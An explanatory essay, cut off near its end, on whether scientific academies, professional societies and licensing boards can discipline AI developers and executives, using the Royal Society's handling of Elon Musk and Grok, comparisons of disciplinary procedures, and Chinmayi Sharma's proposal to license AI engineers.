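# Can scientific academies and professional societies discipline the conduct of AI developers and executives?

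## What academies, professional societies and licensing boards can do to their members

Scientific academies, professional societies and licensing boards give people standing in science or in a profession, and have some power to take it away. They can reprimand, suspend or expel members, and a few can stop a person from practising their profession. Some people who build and sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems belong to such bodies, which raises the question of whether these powers could change how AI companies behave.

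Suppose an AI company releases a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice in the company's own tests, and users come to harm. The chief executive is a fellow of a national academy, and one of the engineers who approved the release belongs to a computing society. An injured user asks both bodies to act. How each one responds depends on what kind of body it is, what its rules cover and how its procedure works.

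### Four kinds of body

An academy elects distinguished scientists or engineers as an honour. Britain's national academy of science, the Royal Society, can elect at most 85 fellows and 24 foreign members a year by the ordinary route. Membership of its American counterpart, the National Academy of Sciences (NAS), lasted for life until members backed a change to the bylaws in 2019, Eos reported.

A professional society is a voluntary association of people in a field. The main one in computing is the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose members accept its Code of Ethics when they join.

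A licensing board has the legal power to decide who may practise a profession. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2020), for example, is a state agency with nine members appointed by the governor. The Texas Legislature's Engineering Practice Act bars anyone from practising engineering in the state without a licence, although it exempts some company employees.

A certification board is a private body that vouches for specialist competence. It can withdraw its certificate, but practising without one may be lawful. These boards typically give themselves wide discretion. One example is the American Board for Certification in Orthotics, Prosthetics and Pedorthics (ABC), which certifies people who fit artificial limbs and braces. *The Code of Professional Responsibility* (2025) allows ABC's committee to investigate a written complaint about conduct that could harm the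 public, but does not require it to.

### Research conduct and deployment conduct

Academies wrote their codes largely to cover research conduct, meaning honesty and care in doing and reporting research. A scientist breaches these standards by fabricating or falsifying data or by plagiarizing. The chatbot case is about deployment conduct, meaning decisions about releasing, selling, configuring, monitoring or withdrawing an AI system, and a chief executive who is scrupulous about research can still be reckless in those decisions.

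The US National Academy of Sciences' *Code of Conduct* (2024), which the academy's Council approved in December 2018, has seven rules, none of which covers a decision to release a product. Members must do honest research, disclose interests that might seem to influence it, review papers fairly and correct their own errors. They must not harass or bully people in professional settings. They should keep elections and committee deliberations confidential, and must not claim to speak for the academy without its approval. The last rule requires them to follow their employers' codes, but only those "that pertain to research". The chief executive would therefore break the code by publishing doctored test results, but not by releasing the chatbot despite knowing that it had tested badly.

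The Royal Society's rules cover a wider range of conduct, but they are designed to protect the Society's reputation. Its *Code of Conduct and Disciplinary Regulations*, which its Council agreed in February 2022, says fellows must not bring the Society into disrepute and must remember that what they do in other capacities, such as in their jobs, may reflect on it. Misconduct includes "commercial fraud or malpractice" and any behaviour that Council reasonably considers seriously injurious to the Society's reputation or interests. A reckless release could fit that description, though fellows have argued at length over Elon Musk about whether an academy should judge such things at all. The test is also odd, because a fellow whose dangerous product attracted no attention would arguably have done the Society no injury. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Fellows’ Code of Conduct* applies more clearly,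 because it covers misconduct "in professional life (including research)".

ACM's Code of Ethics comes closest to covering the chatbot. Its 2018 revision included a principle on machine learning. As Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* reported at the time, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should keep reassessing them while it is in use, "or it should not be deployed". An engineer who approved the chatbot's release and never looked at it again would have a case to answer. The American Statistical Association (ASA) can also sanction members for what they do at work, particularly when they hold leadership positions in the association.

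State engineering boards routinely make this kind of decision, provided the work legally counts as engineering. The Texas board can discipline an engineer for gross negligence, incompetency or misconduct in practice, whether or not the work involved research.

### From a quiet word to a lost licence

The mildest response is a private conversation. At the Royal Society, a Council member or the Executive Director can settle a minor matter by talking to the fellow and keeping a note. ACM can offer "remediation", an agreed way of putting things right, and keep the terms largely confidential. Required apologies, formal written warnings and reprimands are more severe. They cause the member some embarrassment, but not much if nobody else hears of them.

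ACM can bar a member from attending its conferences, volunteering, or publishing in its journals and proceedings, and can suspend or expel the member. According to SIGCHI, ACM's special interest group on human-computer interaction, a ban may cover a single conference series or every ACM conference and publication. ACM keeps a protected database of violations so that conference chairs and editors can enforce the bans. A ban could seriously damage the career of a university researcher who depends on ACM conferences, but it would probably have little effect on the head of an AI company beyond ruling out keynotes at those conferences.

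A member expelled from an academy loses the honour and its privileges. An expelled fellow of the Royal Society can no longer vote or nominate candidates, and Council can refuse that person entry even to events open to the public. Expulsion does not affect the person's job, salary or shares. Members of a voluntary body can also free themselves from its rules by resigning, which a Royal Society fellow can do by writing to the President.

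Licensing boards have more power than academies and professional societies because an engineer who gives up a licence also gives up the work that requires it. The Texas Administrative Code's *Enforcement Actions for Violations of the Acts or Board Rules* lists sanctions ranging from an informal reprimand through probation and suspension to revocation. The board can add a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation of the engineering law, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Its table of suggested sanctions, published by the Texas Secretary of State, sets a one-year suspension and a $2,500 penalty for altering another engineer's work, and revocation for practising on a suspended licence. An engineer who wants a revoked licence back needs the votes of at least six board members.

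Losing a private certificate is more serious than being expelled from a society but less serious than having a license revoked. The person loses a credential that employers may want to see, but can often keep working.

### How a complaint proceeds

Anyone may complain to the Royal Society about a fellow, and the Society may also open a case based on public reports. The Executive Director informs the President, who appoints one of the Society's officers to investigate. That officer can interview the fellow, take statements and consult outside experts. If the officer finds no case to answer and the President agrees, the case ends. Otherwise it goes to the Conduct Committee, which consists of at least five members of Council, the Society's governing board, and can add two fellows with relevant expertise. The committee holds a hearing and decides by majority whether the allegation is more likely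 true than not. It then recommends a sanction to Council, which makes the decision. The fellow has 30 days to appeal, normally because of new evidence or a serious procedural error.

Council cannot expel a fellow on its own. Under Statute 18 of the October 2025 statutes (still cited as Statute 17 in the disciplinary regulations), it must first conclude that the fellow's conduct is "injurious to the character or interests of the Society". It may then require the fellow to resign. If the fellow does not resign within a month, Council writes to all fellows proposing expulsion and puts the proposal to a special general meeting, with at least four weeks' notice. Fellows can attend and vote in person or online.

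At least two-thirds of the fellows present must vote for expulsion, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The quorum is 21, so in principle 14 fellows could expel a colleague. If the motion passes, the President or a Vice-President orders the person's name cancelled in the register and pronounces them expelled in a set form of words.

After the investigation, at least about two months pass between the request to resign and the vote. The President can also halt a case while a court, a regulator or the fellow's employer deals with the same matter. If a chatbot injured people, there would very likely be a court case, so the Society could wait years.

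Under the bylaws of the US National Academy of Sciences, as amended in June 2025, its Council can rescind or suspend a membership by a two-thirds vote, without a general meeting. But the academy investigates allegations itself only in internal matters, such as leaks about elections or problems at its journal, *PNAS*. According to the web page for its *Code of Conduct*, every other complaint needs the public record of an investigation by an organisation with jurisdiction, usually an employer, a journal or a funding agency.

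In the chatbot case, the employer is the company that the accused runs, no journal published the product, and probably no funding agency paid for it. A finding by a court or regulator might serve, since the academy's list of investigators includes only the usual ones, but the complainant would still have to identify a rule that the chief executive had broken.

For a complaint that does clear this hurdle, the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary of the NAS Conduct Review Process* sets out the rest:

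- The Home Secretary, or the International Secretary for international members, decides whether the alleged conduct could breach the code. If it could, that officer appoints an Assessment Panel of at least five members and asks the accused to respond.
- The panel reports to a standing Conduct Committee, which advises Council.
- Council approves the recommended action or sends the case back to the committee.
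- The member has 60 days to appeal to the academy's president, and can argue only that the academy failed to follow its own process.

The process has no stated standard of proof, which makes some sense when another institution has already established the facts. Deliberations stay secret, but the National Academy of Sciences publishes the results. Its *Conduct Review Outcomes* page lists names, dates and the section breached for three rescinded memberships and one five-year bar, all under the rules on research practice and the treatment of other people.

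ACM investigates complaints itself. Individuals can file a complaint about any member, typically within 180 days of the alleged violation, though the chair of ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics can accept later ones. Harm from a deployed system may well take longer than 180 days to surface. Under the 2022 version of ACM's enforcement procedures, the chair first decides whether to pursue the complaint. If so, ACM staff or committee members conduct a preliminary inquiry, which ACM tries to finish within six months. The chair then decides whether the member broke the code and recommends a penalty.

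A member who disagrees can have a hearing before ACM's Council or, if ACM offers it, before three Council members picked at random by ACM. Council must decide whether the violation more likely than not occurred, and whether it shows a lack of integrity or gives other reasonable cause for action. A decision requires the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, including those absent, or two of the three members on the smaller panel. The member has 30 days to appeal to an ACM Appeals Committee, which now hears the appeals that once went to ACM's president.

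The biggest obstacle to an AI case is that ACM can decline or defer any complaint. Its procedures specifically mention disputes in which another organisation has a more substantial interest, and disputes already under legal action or government investigation. A serious AI incident will often fall into one of these categories.

ACM also has little experience with such cases. In 2023, a committee reported in *Communications of the ACM* that ACM received five to ten complaints a year under its Code of Ethics, of which two to five were in scope and had enough evidence to investigate. Complaints about publications ran at about 100 a year. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists 62 new claims about authorship, including plagiarism, and 14 about peer review in the 2025 financial year. ACM therefore mostly handles complaints about research conduct. The results also mostly stay private. ACM may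 announce a Council decision to its members, but when the 2023 committee proposed telling more people about serious violations, a law firm advised that the risk of a defamation claim was "significant".

A state engineering board has paid investigators and legal authority. Texas is broadly representative, though details differ between states. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors accepts complaints from anyone, even anonymously, but says on its *Complaints* page that it lacks the staff to pursue mere suspicion. Complaints that allege possible harm to the public take priority. Board staff gather the evidence, and the executive director can close a case that lacks merit or lies outside the board's jurisdiction.

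If a violation appears evident, the executive director may offer the engineer a consent order, which the board can accept or reject. The engineer can also ask for a meeting to present more evidence, under the Texas Administrative Code's *Informal Settlement Conferences* rule. If neither settles the matter, it becomes a contested case with a formal hearing. An engineer who loses a licence can challenge the revocation in a district court.

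The board must also suspend an engineer's licence temporarily if it finds that their continued practice would be a continuing and imminent threat to public welfare. It can do so without notice or a prior hearing. A preliminary hearing follows within 14 days and a final one within 61.

The standard of proof that boards must meet varies by jurisdiction. Most American jurisdictions require a preponderance of the evidence, the same more-likely-than-not test that the Royal Society and ACM use, while a minority require "clear and convincing" evidence, as UNLV's *Professional Licensure* explains. The choice of standard can decide a case. Washington State's Supreme Court held in *Nguyen v. State of Washington, Department of Health Medical Quality Assurance Commission* (FindLaw) that a doctor was entitled to the stricter test, and in 2002 the Washington Court of Appeals reversed the revocation of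 an engineer's licence because the case had been decided under the wrong standard of proof.

Licensing boards also handle far more cases than ACM. The Texas board handles more than 600 enforcement cases a year, according to the website of the surveyors' society TSPS. The state has over 69,000 professional engineers. The board keeps a complaint confidential while it investigates, but under the Texas Administrative Code's *Complaints* rule, confidentiality ends once formal charges are filed.

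The table sets the four procedures side by side.

| Body | Who may complain | Who investigates | Proof needed | Heaviest sanction | Is the result published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society | Anyone | An officer of the Society, then its Conduct Committee | Balance of probabilities | Expulsion, by two-thirds of fellows present | No duty to publish, but all fellows receive notice of an expulsion vote |
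| National Academy of Sciences | Anyone with the public record of an outside finding (not needed for internal matters) | The outside body; an academy panel reviews the record | None stated | Loss of membership, by two-thirds of Council | Yes, with the member's name |
| ACM | Any individual, typically within 180 days | ACM staff or ethics committee members | More likely than not | Expulsion | At ACM's discretion, to its members |
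| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors | Anyone, even anonymously | Board staff | Preponderance of the evidence in most states, clear and convincing evidence in some | Revocation of the licence | Complaint information is no longer confidential after formal charges |

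## Should an academy judge what its members do outside research

Elon Musk, a fellow of the Royal Society, runs Tesla and SpaceX, owns the social media platform X, and founded xAI, which developed the chatbot Grok. Since August 2024, fellows and other scientists have repeatedly asked the Society to discipline him, but it has never opened a formal case. Most of the complaints concern his politics and posts, but one concerns an AI product, so the dispute is probably the closest real parallel to the chatbot case.

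### Two years of complaints about Elon Musk

The Royal Society elected Elon Musk in 2018 for his work on space travel and electric cars. In the summer of 2024, some fellows grew concerned about how he was using X. That August, 74 of them wrote to the Society's president, Adrian Smith, to ask whether Musk was "a fit and proper person" to hold the honour, according to Campaign against Climate Change's *Elon Musk remains a Fellow of the Royal Society*. Cherwell's *Oxford professor resigns from Royal Society over Elon Musk’s fellowship* puts the number of fellows at around 1,800, so about 4% of them signed.

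According to *No sacred cows*, an opinion column in The Spectator Australia, Smith consulted lawyers, who advised that Musk had not broken the code of conduct. The column also raised the possibility that Musk could sue for discrimination if the Society excluded him over his political views.

In November 2024, Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, resigned her Royal Society fellowship. She did not want to share the honour with Elon Musk, who she said seemed to be "modeling himself on a Bond villain", Cherwell reported. Andrew Miller, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, resigned in February 2025, when Musk was leading the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was cutting US research funding. Miller blamed the Society's "inability to take proportionate action" over what he saw as disinformation and attacks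 on evidence-based policy, according to Fortune (2025).

In the same week Stephen Curry, an emeritus professor of structural biology at Imperial College London, published *An open letter to the President of the Royal Society* (2025). He was dismayed by the Society's "continued silence and apparent inaction", according to The Star's *Royal Society to meet after concerns raised over fellow Elon Musk* (2025). By the Free Speech Union's summary, he accused Musk of promoting "unfounded conspiracy theories" and of helping to impose huge cuts and "a regime of censorship" on American science. By 3 March, 3,494 people had signed. Curry had invited scientists from any country to sign, whether or not they were fellows, so the number is weak evidence of how the fellowship would vote.

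More than 150 fellows met that evening. Times Higher Education's *Elon Musk survives Royal Society expulsion bid* (2025) described the meeting as a discussion of a proposal to expel Musk. However, the fellows could not have expelled him at the meeting, because Council had not first required him to resign. Afterwards the Royal Society (2025) announced that fellows had agreed on "the need to stand up for science". The announcement did not mention the proposal.

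Later that month Smith told fellows in a confidential letter that there would be no investigation. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society condemned over inaction on Elon Musk fellowship* (2025) reports that Council thought judging fellows' views and actions, "particularly those that might be regarded as political", could do more harm than good.

Paul Nurse, a Nobel-winning geneticist who was due to succeed Smith, wrote to Musk to set out the concerns and suggest that Musk resign. Nurse later told the Financial Times that he had received no reply. The suggestion was not a formal demand from Council, so Musk faced no penalty for ignoring it.

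Curry admitted in *Conduct Unbecoming* (2025) that he considered letting the matter go after Musk left DOGE in May 2025. Then in September Musk spoke by video link to an anti-immigration rally organised by the far-right campaigner Tommy Robinson. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society will not expel Musk over anti-immigration comments* (2025) reported that he told the crowd "violence is coming to you" and "you either fight back or you die". Council discussed the speech on 1 October and again declined to act. In *A statement from the President of the Royal Society*, Smith (2025) wrote that the Society's role was not "to police the personal political opinions of individual Fellows". But he added that it could and would criticise fellows, and he criticised Musk by name for the speech.

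Nurse took over as president at the start of December and was answering questions about Grok within weeks. In interviews marking the start of his term, he criticised people who put ideology ahead of evidence, according to the Royal Society's *New President speaks out on challenges to science* (2025).

### The complaint about Grok

In early January 2026, users were getting Grok to produce sexualised images, some of minors, which were appearing on X. The Financial Times asked Nurse whether Musk should keep his fellowship. Curry's *Critique of comments by the President of the Royal Society* (2026) reproduces a long extract from the interview. Nurse called the pictures "a disgrace" and had no objection to criticising Musk publicly. But he said the academy should not start "making judgments" about fellows' "character and behaviour", and should expel them only if their science proved "faulty or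 fraudulent or highly defective".

Musk had posted on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That addresses the users' responsibility, but the complaint about deployment is that xAI released a tool that would make such images on request and kept it running. xAI said it had taken down illegal images of children, and on 9 January it restricted image generation to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this merely turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Politicians in Britain, France and the EU were already threatening X with fines and bans.

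Musk's posts and his rally speech are expressions of opinion, however ugly, so Smith's argument in October applies to them. His work at DOGE is harder to classify because it consisted of acts, but they were the acts of a government. Nurse pointed out that punishing Musk for cutting research budgets would put the Society in difficulty if Patrick Vallance, a fellow who is now Britain's science minister, ever had to cut one. Curry replied that governments are entitled to set budgets, and that the objection to Musk was that he made the cuts chaotically, for ideological reasons and without evidence. This is a real distinction, but to apply it the Society would have to decide which government cuts were careless and which were merely severe, and it is hard to imagine it doing so without taking a political side.

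One complaint about Musk is usually treated as a matter of misinformation, but it belongs at least partly with the complaints about Grok. According to Curry's *A year of inaction* (2026), after buying X, Musk removed the teams who worked against deceptive material and had the platform's algorithm changed to boost his own posts. Changing what a recommendation algorithm promotes is a decision about how to configure an automated system, even if it leads more people to read the owner's opinions.

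Smith's reason for not disciplining Musk does not apply to Grok, because an image generator's missing safeguards are hard to describe as a political opinion. Nurse therefore needed a broader argument in January than Smith did in October.

### Why Nurse would judge only the science

Nurse treats election to the fellowship as recognition of an achievement, which remains real whatever the person does later. "I'm afraid there's many bad people around, but they have made scientific advances," he told the Financial Times. He pointed to a portrait of Isaac Newton, a former president of the Society, and called him "a very nasty piece of work" whom people nonetheless revere. He also said fellows do not have to like each other or agree, because the Society is neither a "dining club" nor a "political party".

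Michele Dougherty, the Astronomer Royal, has defended Musk's fellowship in similar terms, saying he has "done a lot for improving our ability to get into space" (Henrys, *Astronomer Royal defends decision to keep Elon Musk as Royal Society fellow*).

Punishing behaviour unrelated to research also risks purges, because whoever has the votes can decide which behaviour counts, and the next majority may target different people. Something like this happened in New Zealand. In 2021 the philosopher Robert Nola and the medical scientist Garth Cooper co-authored a magazine letter criticising plans to bring mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge) into the school science curriculum. They then faced disciplinary proceedings at the Royal Society of New Zealand, which dropped the case in March 2022. Both men resigned within a week anyway, complaining of the academy's "untoward political focus", according to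 Times Higher Education's *New Zealand professors in Māori science row quit Royal Society* (2022). The case is good evidence against disciplining people for their opinions, but much weaker evidence about AI releases, because it involved no product and no injured users.

Some fellows at the March 2025 meeting feared that removing Musk would expose science to accusations of politicisation. *If the Royal Society expels Musk, it could harm trust in science* (2025), an op-ed reposted by the Science Media Centre, makes the same prediction in its title. Nobody can check it, because the Society has apparently not expelled anyone for 150 years. Inaction has also led to two resignations and a great deal of bad publicity. In early 2025 an expulsion would probably have looked political whatever reason the Society gave, since Musk was then a prominent member of a government cutting science budgets. An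 expulsion over sexualised images of children would have been much easier to explain.

Academies also have no particular skill in investigating companies, which supports Nurse's position. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Disciplinary Regulations* (2025) begin by noting that the academy "is not a regulatory body". A committee of chemists and botanists would struggle to work out whether xAI had tested an image generator properly. But it might not have to, because under the Royal Society's regulations, if a court, regulator or employer has already reached a finding, the Conduct Committee should rely on it except in unusual circumstances.

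The main weakness in Nurse's position is that it fits researchers much better than industrialists. The Royal Society's statutes allow people to become fellows through "global scientific leadership" as well as through contributions to knowledge. It is not obvious what faulty or fraudulent science would mean for someone whose contribution was to build companies, so either nothing they do could justify expulsion or their products have to count. Nurse said in 2026 that fellows earn election through research "or their role in delivering applications of science for the public good". If delivering useful applications can earn the honour, delivering harmful ones seems relevant to whether a person should keep it, whatever their personal character. Admittedly, the Society honoured Musk for rockets and cars rather than for chatbots, and his achievements with rockets still stand.

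### What fellows agreed to

Curry bases the case against Musk on the Royal Society's own rules. Its code describes fellowship as a privilege "predicated on adherence to particular standards of conduct", and new fellows must promise in writing to follow the code. Musk was elected four years before Council agreed the current version, but it still applies to him because the Society's statutes bind every fellow to whatever code is in force at the time. Curry therefore asks only whether Musk broke an agreement, and treats Musk's character and party politics as irrelevant.

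Bishop's objection is about the Society's credibility. In March 2025 it had just promised to defend American scientists while continuing to honour the man she held responsible for the attacks on them. She compared this to giving bandages to people your own dog is savaging without restraining the dog.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, also called for Musk's expulsion, but only because of "the huge damage he is doing to scientific institutions in the US". He specifically set aside Musk's conspiracy theories and what Hinton called his Nazi salutes. That narrower case is easier to defend than a complaint about everything Musk has said and done, because it would leave fellows free to hold any opinion. Musk replied that only "craven, insecure fools care about awards and memberships", though he also asked which of his actions needed correcting. *Elon Musk labels Geoffrey Hinton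 ‘carelessly ignorant, cruel’ after ‘godfather of AI’* (Hogg, 2025) covers the exchange, which took place on X.

Curry relies mainly on four provisions of the Royal Society's code, and they differ a good deal in strength.

Section 1.5 helps him most. Fellows must not "act or fail to act" in a way that would undermine the Society's mission or bring it into disrepute. The section makes no exception for business, politics or private life, and "fail to act" seems to cover leaving a harmful product online. The mission includes encouraging the use of science "for the benefit of humanity", which is difficult to reconcile with software that makes sexualised pictures of children. Disrepute is harder to show. Most people who were disgusted by Grok presumably blamed xAI and did not know that its founder belonged to an academy. The open letter drew attention to the connection, but that means the campaign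 against Musk caused some of the disrepute it complained of.

Section 4.19 requires fellows speaking in a personal capacity to "strive to uphold" the Society's reputation, so they only have to try. It could apply to Musk's posts, but it has little to do with Grok.

Section 4.20, on what fellows do in other roles, looks most relevant to deployment, but it requires only that they "be mindful" of how this may reflect on the Society. A chief executive could be mindful of this and still release the chatbot, so the section would be almost impossible to break on its own. It mainly confirms that the broader duty in section 1.5 still applies at work.

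Under section 5.21, fellows accept that a breach "may trigger enforcement action". The word "may" allows Council to find a breach and do nothing, or to send a written warning.

Curry is therefore right that the code covers conduct outside research, and Nurse's position is best read as a proposal for a different code. His position is even harder to reconcile with the disciplinary regulations, whose examples of misconduct include a conviction that leads to three months or more in prison, even if the crime was unrelated to science. Nurse told the Financial Times that he was sure the Society had included murderers in the past, but the present rules would give it grounds to remove a member convicted of murder.

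Curry goes too far when he calls Musk's actions "clear contraventions". The test for misconduct is serious injury to the Society, and reasonable people could have disagreed about whether Musk had caused any, at least before Grok. Curry's better point is that the Society has never explained why it thinks Musk complied. If Council had published two pages applying section 1.5 to the facts, fellows could have argued with its reasoning instead of guessing at it.

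If the Royal Society wants Nurse's rule, it could copy the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, which interprets its misconduct rules "primarily in terms of scholarly fitness". The Royal Academy of Engineering takes nearly the opposite approach to professional life, and its code mentions reputation only in connection with personal behaviour. That approach makes sense for engineers, many of whom do their most important work inside companies.

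### Could a rule cover reckless releases but not opinions

Section 1.5 is broad enough to cover Grok, but it is also broad enough to cover a speech, which is the problem that worried Smith. A narrower rule might look something like this:

> A fellow must not release a product, or keep it available, when they know or ought to know that it is likely to cause serious harm and they have not taken the precautions that competent developers would take. Expressing an opinion or taking part in lawful politics does not breach this rule.

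The wording is invented, and so are the three cases that follow.

A hypothetical fellow who heads an AI company writes newspaper columns calling fears about AI hysterical, and pays for advertisements against a bill to regulate it. Her company tests its models as carefully as its competitors do. Many of her colleagues find the columns irresponsible and embarrassing. She has not broken the narrow rule, because her products are no more dangerous than anyone else's and the rule does not cover opinions. A hostile Council could at least argue that she had brought the Society into disrepute under section 1.5 of the current code, so the narrow rule protects unpopular fellows better.

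Suppose a fellow's staff warn him a week before launch that the company's new image tool will turn photographs of real people, including children, into fake nudes. He launches on schedule, complaints arrive the next day, and he leaves the tool running for three weeks. He has broken the rule, and the committee can reach that finding without considering his politics. The rule would also cover him if he had told his staff not to send him test results, because it includes what a member "ought to know". Without those words, the safest course for an executive would be to avoid finding out.

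A fellow who owns a social network orders his engineers to change its ranking algorithm so that every user sees his posts. Some of the posts make false claims about a vaccine, and vaccination rates fall. Changing the algorithm is a deployment decision, but it did harm only because of what the posts said. To call the decision reckless, the committee would have to decide that his claims were false and dangerous. A scientific academy can judge claims about vaccines, but it is much less able to judge claims about immigration or crime, and it would soon receive complaints about both.

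It seems better to leave the platform owner out of the rule unless he lied to users about how the ranking worked, in which case the committee could punish the lie without judging his views. This excludes Curry's complaint about X's algorithm, one of his three main charges against Musk, but it gives the rule a fairly clear limit. The rule applies when a committee can establish the harm and the carelessness without assessing the fellow's own opinions. Most dangerous products would meet that condition, including the chatbot that gave bad medical advice.

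To apply the rule to Grok, someone would still have to show what Musk personally knew about the image tool, when he knew it, and whether he made the key decisions. The images alone do not establish any of this. An official investigation might, and one was under way by February 2026, according to Curry, but investigators may focus more on what the company did than on what its founder knew.

The rule would also leave Council free to decide whether to act, so a Council that did not want a dispute with the world's richest man could decline to start one, however the rule was worded.

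### The planned revision of the code

In February 2026, Curry asked the Society to update its code to cover fellows who move from science into "more questionable activities, political or otherwise". He thought the current version assumed that fellows would be practising scientists. He also wanted the new version to protect free speech and good-faith debate explicitly.

Later that year Nurse announced a revision of the code in his Anniversary Day Address, the president's annual speech to the Society. Curry quoted the passage in an open letter dated 7 December, *The Musk-shaped holes in the Anniversary Day Address* (2026). The Executive Director will revise the code with fellows, helped by honorary fellows who have worked as judges. The new code will cover "both scientific conduct and personal behaviour" and take account of the different categories of people it applies to, their employers and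 where they work.

This differs from what Nurse told the Financial Times in January, when he wanted the Society not to judge behaviour. The two positions are compatible if the Society reserves expulsion for bad science and uses warnings or suspension for everything else. Other academies have expelled members for harassment, which is another likely reason for including personal behaviour. Curry was not convinced, and wrote that he looked forward to seeing whether the Society "has the courage to follow through".

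For AI companies, a lot depends on how the drafters treat conduct at work. A code that covers only scientific conduct and personal behaviour could miss a decision to release a chatbot, which is not scientific conduct in the usual sense and not really personal behaviour either. The reference to employers might mean that the code will cover what fellows do in their jobs, or that the Society will leave such conduct to the employer, which would be little use when the fellow runs the company. The drafters could avoid the problem by adding "professional life", as the engineers' academy has done.

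A new rule would probably not apply to the images that Grok produced in January, because the Royal Society's current regulations require it to judge a case by the regulations in force when the conduct took place.

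## Should AI engineers need a licence to practise

Under a stricter Royal Society code, an executive might lose an honour, but the company could go on releasing the same products with the same staff. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in a 2025 *Washington University Law Review* article that anyone who builds commercial AI products should need a licence, as doctors do, and should risk losing it for careless work.

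Sharma does not think regulators or courts can deal with AI harms on their own. Governments cannot match AI companies' salaries, so they lack experts, and people harmed by AI struggle to prove what went wrong. Engineers understand the systems and make the important choices about them before anyone gets hurt.

### How the licence would work

The plan starts with a statute that makes it illegal to build commercial AI without a licence. American states license most professions, but Sharma would prefer a federal law because AI products cross state lines easily. Academic researchers and open-source contributors would not need a licence, just as a doctor who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine. This distinction would be hard to draw inside an AI company, where a model can be a research project one month and a product the next.

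The statute would create a licensing board, which would decide what counts as AI engineering. Training a model would count. Sharma leaves open whether compiling the training data or testing the finished model would, because she wants the definition to change with the field. If the board left out testing and approval for release, the licence would not cover most deployment conduct.

Entrants would need a suitable education. Sharma says very few AI degrees require courses in safety, security or ethics, and she would make those subjects compulsory. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), an earlier and shorter version of the proposal, let the board decide whether applicants should also pass an exam or have some years of experience.

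The board and the professional associations would then write binding practice guidelines. Sharma would model these on the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years preparing it, with field tests and public comment. By comparison, she finds ACM's Code of Ethics and the US government's voluntary standards for AI "threadbare".

Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the guidelines. A tribunal of the engineer's peers would investigate and could impose anything from extra training or a fine to loss of the licence.

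Finally, people harmed by an AI product could sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they were never the engineer's customers. A waiver in the terms of service would not protect the engineer. But the court would apply customary care, the standard used for doctors and lawyers, and judge the engineer by what competent members of the profession do. Expert witnesses would have to establish what competent engineers do, and a jury could not substitute its own view of what was sensible. Sharma presents this as a benefit to engineers, since some AI errors are inevitable and juries may blame a careful engineer for a bad result.

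### A companion chatbot with unfinished tests

Suppose an engineer is in charge of testing a companion chatbot, which simulates a friend or romantic partner. Her team has written tests of how it responds when a user hints at self-harm, including late in a long conversation. Half the tests have not been run when her manager tells her to approve a Friday release because a competitor is launching on Monday.

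Today an engineer can object to a chatbot's release, and if she belongs to ACM she can cite its code of ethics. Her manager can ask a colleague to approve the release instead, or release the chatbot without any engineer's approval, because no licensing law requires that approval. She could resign or go to the press, but Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warns that developers who put the public before their company often suffer serious personal consequences. If a user later dies, the family will probably sue the company, and the engineer may appear only as a witness.

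Under Sharma's system, the board might have a guideline that requires complete self-harm tests for companion products. The engineer cites the guideline and refuses in writing. Her manager can still ask a colleague, but the colleague could also lose a licence. The company also has a financial reason to wait, because Sharma expects employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors. The launch probably slips by a week or two.

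If somebody approves the release anyway and a user is harmed, the user's family can complain to the tribunal and sue whoever signed. Sharma expects the guidelines to make engineers record their decisions, as doctors record consultations, so the family's lawyers would have a good chance of finding a record of the first engineer's refusal.

Sharma compares engineers to hospital doctors. A hospital's managers control its budget, but they cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would make the care negligent. Similarly, she argues, Meta could not make its engineers open-source highly capable models if their profession prohibited it. How often licensed professionals actually refuse orders is a separate question.

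An AI engineer who refuses to release a chatbot has less power to stop it than a surgeon who refuses to operate. A hospital cannot operate without a surgeon, but once a chatbot has been built, anyone with the right access to the company's servers can switch it on. The engineer's refusal only matters if the law forbids release without a licensed engineer's approval.

Construction is a better model than medicine for licensing AI engineers, and Sharma draws on it too. In 1981 a walkway collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The engineer argued that each engineer on the project was responsible only for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee disagreed and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma suggests that whoever gives final approval to an AI product should likewise be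 responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

Even with a seal, the manager can easily shorten the list of tests to finish them by Friday. The guideline would therefore have to specify which tests a companion chatbot needs and what result counts as a pass.

The customary care standard could also work against the family. Under ordinary negligence law, their lawyer can argue that the whole industry tests companion chatbots too little. That argument fails under customary care, because the engineer only has to show that she did what other competent engineers do. If most companies released chatbots with half the tests unfinished, the custom would protect her. A strict guideline would solve this, so the family's prospects would depend on whether the engineers who wrote the guidelines were willing to slow their own work.

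The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) makes a narrower proposal. It wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" to meet the same standards as licensed professional engineers. It says other technical staff on these projects should meet the same professional and ethical standards. Its examples of critical fields are energy, water, healthcare, transportation and infrastructure. AI that controls a power station would clearly be covered, but a companion chatbot might not be, even though some of its users would be at risk of suicide. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would gain work and status if its position became law, though that does not make the position wrong.

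### Whether AI has a standard of care

A licensing board needs a body of knowledge to test applicants on and a standard to judge them by, and AI engineering may not have either. Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, gives a careful account of this problem in *AI Malpractice* (2024). Choi had previously argued that courts should treat software developers as professionals.

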